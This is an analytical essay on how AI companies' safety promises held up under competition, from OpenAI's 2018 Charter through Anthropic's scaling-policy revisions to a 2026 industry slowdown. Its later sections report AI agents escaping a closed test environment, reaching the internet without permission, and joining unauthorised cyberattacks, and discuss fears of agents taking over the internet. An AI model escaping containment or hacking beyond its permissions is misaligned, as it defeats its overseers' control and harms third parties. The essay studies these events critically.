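In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI worried that the last stage of AI development would become a race with no time for precautions. It therefore promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building artificial general intelligence first, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start helping it. A typical trigger would be a better than even chance that the other project would succeed within two years.

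In the Oxford model, this amounts to having no enmity towards a careful rival, and a runner-up that doesn't mind losing has no reason to cut back on safety. But the Charter gave nobody outside OpenAI the job of judging whether the rival shared OpenAI's values, whether it was careful enough and whether it was really ahead. The decision therefore stayed with the people who had the most to lose by stepping aside. If they had an independent 60 percent chance of accepting each of the three points, they would step aside only about 22 percent of the time. The Charter also committed OpenAI to staying at the cutting edge, on the grounds that advocacy alone would not be enough, which gave its staff a principled reason to keep racing.

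In 2019 OpenAI said that it would need billions of dollars for computing power and staff to stay at the cutting edge, and that no existing legal structure suited it. So it created a "capped-profit" company controlled by the non-profit. The first investors could earn up to 100 times what they put in, and anything beyond that would go to the non-profit. Microsoft invested $1 billion that year and much more later.

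OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) cites both the Charter's promise and the profit cap as protections against bad incentives. The cap was meant to keep investors' hopes of unlimited profit from pushing OpenAI to release something catastrophic. The cap was loose, since an investor who had put in $1 billion would still want more profit until the return reached $100 billion.

### Who could overrule whom in November 2023

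On 17 November 2023 the board of OpenAI's non-profit dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Four of the board's six members made the decision; the other two were Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Altman returned as chief executive five days later.

| | Formal power | Practical power |
|---|---|---|
| **Non-profit board** | Could appoint and dismiss the chief executive | Could not run the company without its staff |
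| **Staff** | None over the board | More than 700 of about 770 threatened to leave |
| **Microsoft** | No seat on the board | Supplied the computing power and offered jobs to Altman and anyone who followed him |
| **Other investors** | No vote on the dismissal | Could abandon a planned purchase of employees' shares that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion |

The staff had financial reasons to side with Altman, but many also admired him, and the board gave them almost no explanation. Even Ilya Sutskever, one of the four directors who had dismissed him, signed the letter demanding his return. Two of the others, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, left the board as part of the settlement. The settlement therefore had a selection effect at the top of the organisation, because it removed directors who had used their power.

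There is little evidence that this was a defeat of safety by profit. A law firm that reviewed the events concluded that the board acted because trust had broken down, not because it was worried about unsafe products or the pace of development, though OpenAI published only a summary of the review. The case is better evidence of how hard it is to enforce a charter. The board had a clear legal right to dismiss Altman, but the staff could have rebuilt much of OpenAI inside Microsoft, which had no Charter. A board that tried to stop a dangerous model would have faced the same threat.

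OpenAI had also made a more measurable promise that July, to devote 20 percent of the computing power it had secured to research on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. Sutskever and Jan Leike led the work. Both resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI broke up their team. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and Fortune reported that the team had never received the promised computing power. Leike went on to pursue the same aim at Anthropic, so in his case pressure changed OpenAI's staff without changing his intentions.

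### The 2025 restructuring

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed that its non-profit give up control of the company. The attorneys general of California and Delaware supervise charities and could have challenged the plan in court. After talks with them, OpenAI announced in May 2025 that the non-profit would keep control.

OpenAI completed the restructuring that October. The business became a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must consider a public purpose as well as profit. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received 26 percent of it and Microsoft 27 percent (Gioino, 2026, *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*). Employees and other investors own most of the rest. The Foundation has more control than its stake suggests, because it appoints and can remove the company's directors. Its safety committee can halt the release of a model, and Delaware's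 attorney general required the directors to consider only the mission when deciding safety questions. At the time, however, nearly the same people sat on the Foundation's and the company's boards, and the restructuring abolished the profit cap.

Many reports also noted that OpenAI had dropped the word "safely" from its mission. Willison (2026), in *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*, traced the change through the non-profit's tax filings and found that the 2024 version no longer mentioned safety. The change is weaker evidence of a retreat from safety than it seems, because the new sentence, that artificial general intelligence should benefit all of humanity, is almost word for word the mission in the 2018 Charter, which also contained the promise to stop competing.

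The disappearance of that promise matters more. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) set out five principles in April 2026, none of which includes stepping aside for a rival. He wrote only that OpenAI would at times need to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. OpenAI had not by then announced that any rival met the Charter's conditions. In *OpenAI just changed its principals. Here's what's changing*, Desmarais (2026) noted that the company now put less emphasis on artificial general intelligence and more on spreading its technology widely.

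Altman argues that superintelligence should be widely distributed because nobody should control it alone. Someone who sincerely believes this has a reason not to hand the lead to a single project, however careful. But The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles* suggests that the belief also suits a company that wants many customers and enormous data centres. Altman helped to found OpenAI in 2015 and wrote the new principles himself, so they were not the work of a newcomer with different aims. Outsiders can't tell whether his aims changed or only his account of them. The non-profit's control, which attorneys general could defend in court, outlasted the profit cap and the promise to stop competing.

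### Google's pledge on weapons

Google's 2018 AI principles, which followed the staff protest over Project Maven, listed uses that the company would not pursue, including weapons and surveillance that violated international norms. On 4 February 2025 Google replaced the list with a promise of human oversight and respect for "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights", which permit many weapons.

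Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a Google executive, explained the change in a blog post. They wrote that democracies should lead in AI, and that companies and governments sharing democratic values should work together to support national security. When Hassabis and his co-founders sold DeepMind to Google in 2014, they had obtained a promise that nobody would use its technology for military purposes. Sundar Pichai was chief executive both when Google adopted the weapons pledge and when it dropped it, so a change of leadership doesn't explain the reversal.

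Hassabis may have changed his mind after Russia's invasion of Ukraine and China's progress in AI, as many people in the industry did. He may also have found that keeping the pledge had become expensive for Google. Either way, nobody outside Google had the power to hold the company to it. Google's staff had forced it to make the pledge when engineers were scarce, but they had much less leverage by 2025.

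### The "race to the top"

Dario Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021. They thought a careful company at the front of the field could make the others more careful too. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls this a "Race to the Top" and describes how it works through hiring. Anthropic adopts a responsible practice, and a researcher with several job offers chooses Anthropic because of it. Amodei asks the researcher to tell the companies she turned down why she did so. After a few such conversations, he says, those companies nearly always become much more interested in the practice.

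This mechanism should work best for inexpensive practices. If a safety measure costs a company $10 million a year and helps it keep twenty researchers, each worth $1 million a year more than a replacement, the company gains $10 million a year by copying it. Delaying a model for six months could cost billions, and avoiding the loss of recruits could not plausibly make up for that. Amodei doesn't say how many of the conversations took place or how many practices spread. He also hears mainly from people who chose Anthropic, and rivals may have had other reasons to change.

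Anthropic's example probably helped safety policies spread among AI companies, but it was only one of several pressures in that direction. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, with rules for what it would do as its models became more dangerous. OpenAI published a similar framework three months later, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026), count 11 other companies with such frameworks and say that the frameworks influenced laws in California, New York and the European Union. But the testing group METR had helped to devise the idea and promoted it to the industry. The British government had also asked companies to publish safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023, and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to produce them.

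Companies can also copy each other's loopholes. In October 2024 Anthropic widened a clause that let it relax its safeguards if a rival went ahead without equivalent ones. Six months later OpenAI added a similar clause to its framework. OpenAI might have added it without Anthropic's example, because any company that fears careless rivals has a reason to want such a clause.

Amodei admits that a leading company also accelerates the field. Anthropic had an early version of its chatbot Claude ready in the summer of 2022 but held it back, partly for fear of starting a race. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and the race began anyway. Ruben Bloom, who works on the forum LessWrong, recalls Anthropic employees telling him in 2022 that the company was committed to not pushing the frontier of AI capabilities, but by 2026 Anthropic's models were at that frontier.

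### The pause commitment

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy defined levels of dangerous ability, such as being able to help someone make a biological weapon, and matched each to a set of safeguards. It also contained a pause commitment, a promise to stop training or releasing models if one was about to reach a level before the matching safeguards were ready.

Anthropic's promise allowed exceptions from the start. Williams and Freund explain that the 2023 version let the company loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless actor being about to cause a global catastrophe. Under the 2024 version, a rival needed only to be about to pass one of the danger levels without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then have to admit the overall risk and press the US government to act.

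The policy did change behaviour at Anthropic. In May 2025 the company introduced stricter safeguards against biological and chemical weapons, including filters that block dangerous requests and answers. Holden Karnofsky, who later led the policy's revision, argues in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that Anthropic would not have made these defences so strong without something like the policy. The work required many departments to cooperate, and most had other priorities. Having a written promise settled the argument about whether the work mattered, although Karnofsky is not sure that the work deserved so much effort.

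On 24 February 2026 Anthropic removed the pause commitment. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) attributes the change to a collective action problem: if one company paused while others went ahead with weak safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. It says this had not yet happened but looked likely. Semafor reported that an executive also told TIME it made no sense to make commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead".

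Anthropic (2026) added that its tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a danger level. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, but this did not prove that they were dangerous, and slower laboratory trials finished only after more powerful models had appeared. Governments had also done less than the company had hoped, and the strictest safeguards might be impossible for one company. The research organisation RAND had judged that protection against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible".

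Karnofsky himself doesn't regard the race as a coordination problem, because he thinks some companies close behind would treat a pause by Anthropic as an opportunity. If he is right, these companies resemble Tirpitz, who preferred a naval race to mutual restraint, and no assurance from Anthropic would persuade them to slow down. Karnofsky also argues that the old policy encouraged self-deception. If declaring a model dangerous would force the company to stop for years, its staff would be under pressure to find that the model was not dangerous. This is a good argument against asking a company to judge whether its own trigger has been met, but it could equally support giving that judgement to someone else.

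Karnofsky, who is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, had helped METR develop the original idea but did not join the company full-time until January 2025. He says he pushed for the change for about a year. The company kept the same stated aim and chief executive, but its leaders had changed their beliefs about how to pursue that aim. Rivals were a large part of the reason, even though none had yet forced the company to choose between pausing and falling behind.

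### Promises that depend on rivals

Anthropic's new policy separates what the company will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It keeps the existing safeguards but treats many stronger ones as recommendations for the industry. It also includes three commitments that depend on competitors. Two of them concern "highly capable" models, which the February version defined as able to compress two years of AI progress into one.

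| Situation | What Anthropic promises | Will it delay? |
|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic is at or near a highly capable model, with clear evidence that no rival will soon have one** | A strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, until it has the argument or loses its lead |
| **There is strong evidence that every rival at or near that level has contained the risk** | To match or exceed the rivals' safety | Yes, until it does |
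| **A rival has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost** | A significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

Anthropic's promise to delay when it is ahead relies on the same idea as the Oxford model, that a lead gives a developer room to slow down. Its promise to match careful rivals resembles the strategy of starting Safe and copying the opponent in the laboratory race. But neither promise applies when a careless rival is close behind, which is when the pressure is greatest. The evidence about rivals must also cover all of them. If there were four rivals and Anthropic had an independent 70 percent chance of getting strong evidence about each, it would have evidence about all four only 24 percent of the time.

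Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic's new policy reverses the starting point of the old one. Anthropic used to begin with strict requirements and could loosen them if rivals were careless. Now it begins with looser requirements and tightens them if rivals are careful or it has a clear lead. If two companies each wait for evidence that the other is being careful, both may keep their looser requirements indefinitely.

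Anthropic also has to publish regular reports on the risks of its models and a "roadmap" of safety goals, which it doesn't treat as binding. In Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company reports meeting one goal in October 2026, almost three months early. It had built an automated system to find ways around its biological weapons filters and compared the system with the outside hackers it pays for the same work. This is some evidence that people can keep a promise without the threat of a penalty, though Anthropic both set the goal and judged whether it had been met.

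Later versions restored a little of what the February version had removed. In April, Anthropic clarified that it might pause even where none of the three commitments applied. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, says the company would "strongly consider" pausing in such cases. Another April revision let the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no stake in the company, demand an outside review of a risk report and approve the reviewers. The board still only has to consult the Trust before changing the policy. Version 3.4 was still the latest on the policy page that Anthropic (2026) updated on 2 December. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company had paused the general release of new models in November. The 2023 promise was no longer in force, so it did not require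 this pause.

### Whether Anthropic broke its word

Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the policy, but many people had understood it as binding. In 2023 one of its researchers, Evan Hubinger, rebuked a critic who said it was unclear when Anthropic would pause. Hubinger quoted the policy, which said "we commit to pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models". Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, says employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company in advance. Hubinger replies that he was describing the limits the policy set at the time, not promising that they would never change.

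Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), argues that Anthropic broke important promises. Some people had chosen jobs or withheld criticism because of them, and he expects companies and governments to find it harder to trust one another now. But he thinks announcing the change in advance was more honest than waiting to break the promise. Habryka called the old policy "obviously unworkable" and thought Anthropic was wrong to publish it but right to abandon it. The dispute is therefore more about what Anthropic owes people for having made the promise than whether it should have kept it.

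Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic was responsible for giving the impression of a binding promise. He objects to treating any loosening as dishonourable, because companies that expect this will promise less. Williams and Freund were at first negative about the change but became more positive. They had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and thought it better for the company to say so than to keep the commitment and use the exit clause, which would have tempted it to understate the danger its own models added. They still worry that rivals will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies without publishing more about their risks.

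### Refusing the defence department

In the same week it dropped the pause commitment, Anthropic kept another promise at considerable cost. The US defence department was using Claude under a contract worth up to $200 million. Anthropic allowed most military uses but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The department demanded the right to use the model for any lawful purpose. Defence secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 27 February 2026 to agree, and Amodei refused.

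President Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label intended for suppliers that an adversary might use to sabotage American systems. Losing the contract mattered little to a company with annualised revenue of about $14 billion. The label was a greater threat because it could drive away other customers who worked for the department. Anthropic's executives told a court that the label might cost the company billions of dollars that year.

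Several things made this promise easier to keep than the pause commitment. The prohibited uses were narrow, and everyone could see whether Anthropic had given way. Refusing immediately affected what its own model would do, whereas the benefit of a pause depended on rivals. The refusal also brought some rewards. Claude rose to the top of Apple's American chart of free apps, and hundreds of employees at Google and OpenAI signed a letter supporting the same limits. Mowshowitz concludes that a company taking a stand now offers more hope than one promising to take a stand later.

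Unlike the pause commitment, these limits were also in a contract, so the department could not ignore them. It could still punish Anthropic for insisting on them, and the company had to go to court to resist. In March a federal judge in California blocked the government's measures, finding that they were probably illegal retaliation. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a separate designation while it considered the case, which left Anthropic shut out of defence contracts but able to work with other agencies.

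The department found a replacement within hours. On the evening of the deadline, OpenAI announced its own agreement, which it said also ruled out mass domestic surveillance and required human responsibility for the use of force. But the agreement allowed the department to use OpenAI's models for all lawful purposes, the wording Anthropic had refused to accept.

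## The attempt by AI companies to slow down in 2026

On 12 September 2026, the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic said publicly that AI development should slow down, and two other industry leaders agreed the same day. Less than seven months earlier, OpenAI had taken the defence work that Anthropic had refused.

The companies called their plan to slow down "pacing". In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that training and technical progress would continue under pacing. Companies would keep building more capable models, but slowly enough to make each one safe and to let outside evaluators confirm it. Economists had modelled a very similar arrangement, in which two firms advance no faster than safety research, and found that it can fail when a firm fears its rival is racing.

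### From the July attack to the September essay

In July, AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) escaped from a closed test environment at OpenAI, and hundreds of them took part in an attack on another AI company, Hugging Face. The attack caught OpenAI's officials by surprise, according to Reuters' *OpenAI slows model training to bolster security after Hugging Face hack* (2026). Anthropic and Meta disclosed unauthorised hacks by their own models at about the same time. ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026) reports that only OpenAI's models had escaped from a closed test, and that the others already had internet access.

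On 28 July, employees of the leading companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Fortune (2026) counted more than 1,200 signatures, including those of Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. The signers asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI down, in case that became necessary. Some wanted more than this. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quotes Leo Gao of OpenAI, who compared what was coming to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and said that survival depended on coordinating to slow it.

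OpenAI acted first. On 7 August it said that it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in Astra, an unreleased model, and slowed work on the model, according to Constantin's *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* (2026). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, dated 18 August, cited both Astra and the July attack as reasons for a wider slowdown. The company had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. In this stage of training, a model practises tasks and gets rewards for success. Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI pauses major AI training run over cyber risks* reported that the company's largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold. Altman wrote that the whole field would have to agree on safety standards, but that OpenAI "will act unilaterally in the meantime".

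OpenAI's losses were growing when it slowed down. The Chinese business journalist 刘 (2026) reports in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* that its revenue had grown by 18 percent in the second quarter, to $6.7 billion, while its operating loss had grown from $9.3 billion to $12.3 billion, and that some investors were disappointed. The new monitoring also used about 20 percent as much computing power as the work it monitored. But Altman said the pause would affect only later models and that new ones would still come soon. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, less than four weeks after its warning about the model.

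Three days later, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published an essay on the dangers. Constantin (2026), in *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research*, quotes him as believing that no company had solved alignment (making AI do what its developers intend) and monitoring well enough to keep growing its models at top speed for much longer. The same day, OpenAI reported that its researchers were getting 3.1 days of work from AI agents for each day they worked themselves.

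By 11 September Altman was talking to his staff about a voluntary pause with rival companies. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) links this to resignations and to warnings by former researchers that were widely shared online. Training less could also have solved OpenAI's shortage of computing power, which was so severe that the company had stopped taking new customers for its $200 subscription.

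Amodei published his essay at 10 a.m. the next day. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) records the replies. Elon Musk, who runs the company formerly called xAI, wrote an hour later that "Dario is right". Altman agreed at 12:30, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said at 7 p.m. that the direction was correct though the details needed work. Such statements can matter if the race is a stag hunt, in which each company will hold back only if it expects the others to. But they are easy to make, and the four men had not agreed on how much to slow down.

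### Amodei's plan

Amodei gave two reasons for acting now. AI had begun to help build better AI faster, a process called recursive self-improvement, and he feared this could happen too fast for people to control the results. He also worried that within 6 to 12 months, more capable agents that behaved as badly as those in July could take over the entire internet.

He had seen little value in the 2023 proposals for a pause, because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. The models of that year were too weak to deceive anyone or act on their own, so studying them to learn about dangerous AI was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models do some of these things, so researchers can study the dangerous behavior directly. He argued that an extra year or two of this research could greatly reduce the risk.

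His plan had three steps, which companies and governments could take in any order:

- Each company would admit embedded evaluators, outsiders with nearly the same access as employees, who check whether it keeps its safety promises and report incidents.
- Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of AI progress.
- Democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone could verify them.

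Amodei committed Anthropic to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else. Fudenberg and Koh had suggested using such evaluators to make secret racing harder. In October Anthropic gave six people from METR such access. Anthropic says it cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other groups that let it redact confidential information and ask for delays in publication. The practice had spread to Anthropic's main rival in about two months, although the White House had by then asked for something similar.

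### A second pause and a White House pact

Despite OpenAI's repairs in August, another of its agents reached the internet without permission on 20 September (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*). OpenAI again stopped training its most advanced models, and said it would resume once it had confirmed that it had closed the gap and had tested the system further. This is a better promise than a pause of fixed length because it depends on the danger. But OpenAI would decide for itself when it had met the conditions.

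On 29 September OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the accord as a one-page document that calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and oversight by independent boards. President Trump called it "morally binding", and there is no penalty for ignoring it. Amodei signed but told reporters it was only "a start".

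Basu also mentions a same-day New York Times report that OpenAI's leaders had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the first attacks. If so, the company's problem in the summer was partly the one NASA had in 1986, when people inside had seen the danger but those with the power to act had not listened.

### Words and conduct

In a second essay, published on 30 November, Amodei proposed a law with five elements: risk assessments, compulsory tests and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing. The speed limit would be a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a much more capable new model to help build later ones. A government agency could extend the waiting period.

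Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reports that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next generation of models from November to January. The company was also moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work, including several of the most senior people who had been making its models more capable. It said no incident had prompted the delay, and that it would wait longer if dissatisfied with its progress by January.

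The table sets these statements beside the companies' other actions in the same months.

| | In favour of restraint | In the other direction |
|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic's training** | Delayed its next large run by at least six weeks | Rejected a pause as "infeasible and undesirable" |
| **Anthropic's use of AI to improve AI** | Adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment | Proposed 60 to 90 days for the law, but did not adopt it alone |
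| **Anthropic's releases** | Had paused general release of new frontier models by the end of November | Announced Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November |
| **Anthropic's finances** | Warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks" | Listed its shares on 19 November |
| **OpenAI's training and releases** | Paused training twice | Released GPT-6 Astra in September and GPT-6.2 Sol in November |
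| **OpenAI's finances** | Delayed its share sale until it could "make confident safety decisions" | Sought at least $30 billion from private investors |
| **Google DeepMind** | Hassabis endorsed the direction of Amodei's essay | Credited self-improvement for a leap in its Gemini models on 29 November |

Anthropic's six-week training delay is the largest act of restraint. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes Amodei as saying that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic led by three months, a six-week delay would use up nearly half its lead.

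The experiment's 14-day wait barely changes how Anthropic works, but the much longer wait in the law Amodei wants would change it. If a company finishes a new leading model every 90 days, a 14-day wait keeps the newest model out of research on later models about 16 percent of the time. A 60-day wait would keep it out two-thirds of the time, and with a 90-day wait researchers would always be working with the previous generation.

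Investors do not seem to have minded the delay. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares rose by about 8 percent in early trading on the day of the essay. A photograph caption in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model* (2026) dates the company's listing to 19 November, eleven days before the announcement. Unless investors already knew of the delay, it could not have lowered the price at which Anthropic first sold its shares. OpenAI gave up more by putting off its own listing, but a company that can raise $30 billion privately needs the stock market less.

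### What the companies say holds them back

Competition law normally forbids rivals to agree to limit what they produce, and a joint slowdown could look like such an agreement. Lawfare quotes one leading company as expecting to slow down or pause if others near the frontier verifiably did so too. Such an offer could turn a race into mutual restraint, but the lawyers who would have to approve it can't be sure it is legal. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the industry's request for an exemption "a ruse". Competition law doesn't prevent a company from slowing down by itself. Neither OpenAI's pauses nor Anthropic's delay needed anyone's permission, and Congress could order all the companies to slow down without any agreement among them.

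Amodei is most exact about the constraint China imposes. He wrote that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead, or Chinese projects would overtake them. Anthropic has also argued that democracies must stay ahead and should avoid making it easier for China to catch up. On this view, the lead is a form of slack that the proposed law could use up quickly. Over six generations of models, waits of 60 to 90 days would add up to 12 to 18 months. The actual loss would be smaller because researchers could keep using older models in the meantime, but it could still exceed a lead of a few months.

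Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, replies that the American lead shouldn't be measured in months, because the United States has about nine times as much computing power for AI as China. As AI does more of the research, computing power increasingly serves the same purpose as additional researchers, so a country with more of it could slow down and still recover its speed later. Parrack considers ways this could fail, such as China pooling its computers while American companies keep theirs separate, or export controls on chips breaking down. Some cooperation has also begun. In September, the White House announced a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomes in his second essay.

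The US government wanted to go faster. On the day of the Accord, Trump promised not to "stifle" AI, and Basu sums up the terms offered to the companies as pressing ahead and policing themselves. Congress was less united. Before the November elections, some members begged the Speaker of the House to keep it in session to address AI, and Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to force a pause. Lotz notes that power in Washington was about to shift and that calls for restrictions were growing, so government pressure to go faster may be weaker in 2027.

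### Rival explanations

Amodei says the companies mean what they say and are making sacrifices to act on it. He writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its lead for its mission. The transfer of senior staff supports him, since those people can't improve the next model while they are securing it. So does OpenAI's first pause, which came while it was losing billions and trailing a rival. But outsiders can't rule out more ordinary motives. When OpenAI announced that pause, some people online asked whether companies would start citing safety to explain training runs that had gone badly.

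David Sacks, who has advised Trump on AI, suspected that OpenAI and Anthropic were trying to shape the law. On the night of 12 September he dared them to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, people would know that "this was just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning an attempt by an industry to control its own regulators. The companies have since met part of that challenge. But a leader can gain from a slowdown that applies to everyone, as Britain would have gained from Churchill's naval holiday. Anthropic also gives up little by supporting rules it already follows. The proposed wait would require more of the company, because it is four to six times as long as the one Anthropic has adopted.

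Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, thinks the proposed slowdown is too small. He had compared the AI race to driving at 90 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and had taken Amodei's first essay as a proposal to slow to 50. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) says that after Amodei's second essay he should have written 85 instead of 50. If it took six more generations of models to reach an AI that nobody could stop, waiting 14 days for each generation would gain 84 days in total. Häggström thinks a company on course to destroy the world should stop regardless of what its rivals do. Scott Alexander has argued against stopping alone, and Zvi Mowshowitz and the programmer Vitalik Buterin have replied to him.

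Mowshowitz agrees with much of the proposed law, but not with Amodei's belief that careful work can make the risks very small. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), he grants that safeguards solve most of the problems of today's systems, but doubts that this will remain true of superintelligence. He argues that if even the most careful company is far from careful enough, getting the others to copy it is too small a benefit to justify making the race faster. He and Amodei disagree about how dangerous the technology is, so better evidence of Amodei's sincerity would not settle the matter.

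Dave Karpf, who studies media and politics, also accepts that Amodei is sincere, but thinks his sincerity is irrelevant. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) argues that Amodei puts his commercial ambitions ahead of his concern, since he was not worried enough to delay the listing, and that an industry shouldn't write its own rules. Karpf is especially critical of embedded evaluators. Amodei likens them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but the law requires those supervisors and backs them with heavy fines. Karpf argues that an evaluator who sits beside Anthropic's engineers and earns a fifth of their pay will eventually apply for a job there. He expects something closer to Enron's relationship with Arthur Andersen, the accountants who failed to expose its fraud.

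His objection would hold even if everybody at Anthropic meant well, because it concerns who can overrule them. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026) proposes answering it with a citizens' assembly that represents humanity and is independent of both companies and governments. Such an assembly might be a better judge of what the public wants, but it would need a government to enforce its decisions.

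### What to watch in 2027

The first test comes in January, when Anthropic decides whether to begin training. A delay shows little about its intentions while its rivals are no further ahead. If Google or OpenAI releases a clearly better model and Anthropic still waits because its security work is unfinished, that would be strong evidence of restraint. If Anthropic starts early after a rival's release, it was willing to hold back only while doing so put it at little disadvantage. Anthropic could also lengthen its 14-day wait before any law requires it to, which would be hard to explain as an attempt to gain an advantage.

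Anthropic's response to new laws will test Sacks's explanation. 凤凰网's *一边训练Claude，一边给AI“踩刹车”？* (2026), a Chinese news report, covers a message of 7 December in which Amodei promised that Anthropic would support all five of his elements, with federal rules serving mainly as a minimum that states could exceed. He was answering critics of a leaked text for a federal law, and conceded that its clauses overriding state laws had been too broad. A company that wanted only an advantage would probably support the audits it already undergoes while quietly working to weaken the long waiting period or keep states from going further. Lobbying records and the wording of amendments should show whether Anthropic does this.

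How a company responds when embedded evaluators find a serious problem will test Karpf's prediction. It might fix the problem or hold back a model at real cost, or it might release the model anyway or end the evaluators' access. It will also matter how many evaluators have gone to work for the companies they were checking. OpenAI's share sale will be a comparable test. Altman has said what must come first, so when the company lists, outsiders can ask for evidence that its safety decisions have improved.

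It is harder to find out whether the slowdown is large enough. Another escape like September's, after a second round of repairs, would support Häggström and Mowshowitz. But a year without incident would hardly count against them, because even if the companies' current pace carried a 10 percent chance of disaster each year, nine years in ten would pass without one.
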